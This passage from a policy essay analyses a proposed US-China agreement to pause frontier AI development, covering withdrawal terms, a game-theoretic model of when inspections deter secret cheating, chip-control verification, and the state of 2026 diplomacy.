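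Little would stop a great power from leaving the agreement. Unless each side could switch off the other's chips, the main penalty for a country that left would be damage to its reputation. It could also argue that leaving was legal, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks such a change would probably be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

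Finke therefore recommends:

- a term of five years, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely continue;
- an extension of two years if the members can't agree on its conditions, or an end to the agreement;
- a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on how fast an outsider could act. A state that was far behind might acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume work by the time the outsider was ready. If not for this risk, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because states have used such clauses in ways that damaged past treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in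 2002, and President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", none of them parties to it.

Notice helps against a member that leaves openly. It does nothing about one that stays in and cheats.

### The agreement game

Gan models that case in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, and the chance is still 27 percent if the follower joins. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for longer, but a joint pause of 36 months would lower the risk to 2.3 percent.

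The game itself uses simpler, invented numbers. A country's survival is worth 1 to it, and sole strategic control of AI is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly if they race or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives four payoffs:

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
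| --- | --- | --- |
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff from advancing is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

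Monitoring can change this. The response window, w, is the number of months a country has to discover a secret advance and react before it's too late. The condition for an agreement follows in five steps:

1. Inspectors uncover a secret advance at a rate of m per month, so the chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw).
2. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). The cheat then gets 1.0. If they miss it, the cheat gets 3.2.
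3. Cheating therefore pays 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average, and honesty pays 2.5. Honesty is at least as good if e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2, which means that mw must be at least 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A country signs only if it still does at least as well as in a race, so 27m can't exceed 1.5, the gain from cooperating. The most monitoring that either will pay for is m = 0.0556.
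5. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the window equals the follower's catch-up time, 12 months. Enough monitoring then costs 0.86, leaving each country with 1.64.

With this little monitoring, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, and a secret advance would succeed about 68 percent of the time. A country still wouldn't benefit from cheating, because the 68 percent chance of gaining 0.7 is offset by the 32 percent chance of losing 1.5. But that would do little to reassure a country whose rival was reckless, or whose rival's officials broke the agreement without their leader's knowledge, as Soviet officials might have. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent at the start would take six times as much monitoring. The burden on each country would be 5.2, more than three times what it gains from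 cooperating.

### The shrinking window

The window gets shorter during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. A country that starts cheating after 24 months has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the start. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so its own research goes four times as fast. Copying from the leader doesn't speed up, so the window shrinks by half rather than three quarters.

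| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. The capability lead is the same size then as at the start, so a government that watched only the lead would see no warning.

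Gan also calculates how the date moves when one input changes:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
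| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Month 31.8 is also the last month in which cheating could succeed in a 36-month pause, because after that the leader's scheduled restart would come first. Halving the cost of monitoring would therefore be enough for the whole pause. Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making a secret advance more rewarding.

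Plan A's pause would last five years, far beyond any date in the table. But the cheating country in Gan's analysis can secretly use all its computing power, which Plan A is supposed to prevent. If China could hide only 1.5 percent of its chips, the square-root rule would cut the speed of its own research to about 12 percent of normal. By the catch-up formula, a follower that needed 12 months with all its chips would then need about 26 months. China's hidden stock also wouldn't grow if inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, so the window would stay roughly the same length.

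Chip control could therefore hold off the deadline Gan describes, provided the 98.5 percent estimate is right and auditors can tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work inside a licensed data centre. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, calculating that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a harder goal than catching a paused leader.

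### Rivals of similar strength

The 12-month window assumes that the follower copies most of its progress. If copying supplied only 41 percent of that progress, cooperation would be worthwhile for only 2.5 months. The dispute over how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation therefore matters for diplomacy as well as trade.

A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement could still be possible, because the catch-up time would then need to be at least 3.45 months.

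If two countries are equally capable, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so how long an agreement can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. If 12 months of full-speed progress are enough for a decisive lead, an agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months are enough, the countries can't make an agreement at all. An agreement that let China draw level with the United States, as Plan A's ceiling would, could therefore become harder to maintain once China caught up.

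### How much the game can show

Gan assigns values to survival and control without evidence, and also invents the cost of monitoring, which covers only resources. Inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating can also see military and commercial secrets, and exposing these may matter more to a government than the resources spent. Scher and colleagues accept that their inspections could leak sensitive information.

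The game also assumes a lower risk of catastrophe than the scenario it is based on. If Gan uses the scenario's 80 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, a country that discovers a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, because restarting would recover 0.4 in strategic value but add 0.6 in development spending. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation is then worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

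At the other extreme, a 25 percent risk at full speed makes the threat to end the agreement believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The treaty is therefore of little use if the danger seems modest, though an overwhelming danger makes it hard to threaten to end the treaty.

Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader during the pause, but the leader would restart on schedule and finish first, at month 39.6. If only the finish mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. But it could use a temporary lead for military or intelligence purposes, so both governments would probably want to guard against one.

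### Where the diplomacy stands

The two governments are discussing far smaller measures than either proposal. Their teams talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At their summit later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

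On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could make their reviews more alike and so reduce the competitive handicap that either review causes, but neither country would need the other's consent to release a model. Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

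Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xi spoke of guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. A treaty would need a definition, or a substitute such as a limit on computing power, before inspections were possible.

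The meeting also took place during a new dispute over chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such curbs affect the chances of a pause in opposite ways. They slow the follower's research, which lengthens the response window and makes inspections more feasible, but they also give Beijing a reason to think that Washington wants to win the race rather than stop it.

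Analysts are sceptical about all three summits of 2026. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, who thinks China aimed to keep talking and drag things out. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Some of the pressure for further steps comes from inside the companies. The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in mid-2026 couldn't commit their employers to slowing down, but they asked for government help with the tools for pacing. That request fits Gan's game well, since cheaper monitoring helps an agreement more than any other change Gan tests, and governments can pay for the research before they trust each other. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes the same idea, along with measures to extend the American lead.

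### China would cheat

The most common objection is that China would cheat in secret, and the Soviet biological weapons programme gives it some force. Plan A aims to make the agreement safe even if China cheats as much as it can. That is a sound way to design a treaty, but it depends on finding almost every chip, and nobody has tried it on this scale. China could also cheat without hiding it. Auditors might see a training run and still argue for months about whether it broke the rules, and in the game every month of delay brings the end of the agreement closer.

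China has reason to comply because it is behind, and an agreement that keeps it close is worth more to it than a race it expects to lose. In Gan's model, however, the weaker side is also more tempted to break the agreement. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last until month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

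### The United States would cheat or leave

China has good grounds to worry that the United States would abandon a pause, though American critics raise this concern less often. The United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. It also has the most computing power and the best models, so it would have less far to go if it broke out. Gan's main example assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to an American breach. If that window shrank as computing power grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

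Inspections would have to work equally well in both directions. Plan A would put Chinese auditors in American data centres, which American companies and security agencies would probably resist. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the plan requires. The reader thought that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies instead. A nationalised developer could still obey a treaty, but Chinese inspectors might find it harder to tell its civilian work from its military work.

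### Third states would gain

Alexander thinks that no other country can do much with AI at present, so including the rest is mainly a courtesy. This is plausible for the first years of an agreement, because every large producer of advanced chips is in the United States, China or a country that depends on one of them. Scher and colleagues estimate a couple of years, much less than Plan A's delay, but their estimate is for a pause by the two countries that nobody enforces on the others. If the two countries jointly controlled the chip supply, others would find it difficult to buy the chips they needed. To bring in countries that make their own chips, the treaty would need trade measures like those that helped bring countries into the ozone agreement.

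Chip control becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Alexander expects that a dangerous model might eventually need only a university laboratory's hardware, and he thinks this kind of agreement would then be impossible to police. He expects this to happen within a few decades, so he wants the two countries to finish their safety work within one or two decades.

Some people also worry that tracking so many chips would amount to surveillance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, several critics of Plan A called it a "global panopticon". That seems exaggerated while the rules concern clusters worth half a million dollars, but the description would be fairer if governments had to keep lowering the limit until it reached ordinary people's computers.
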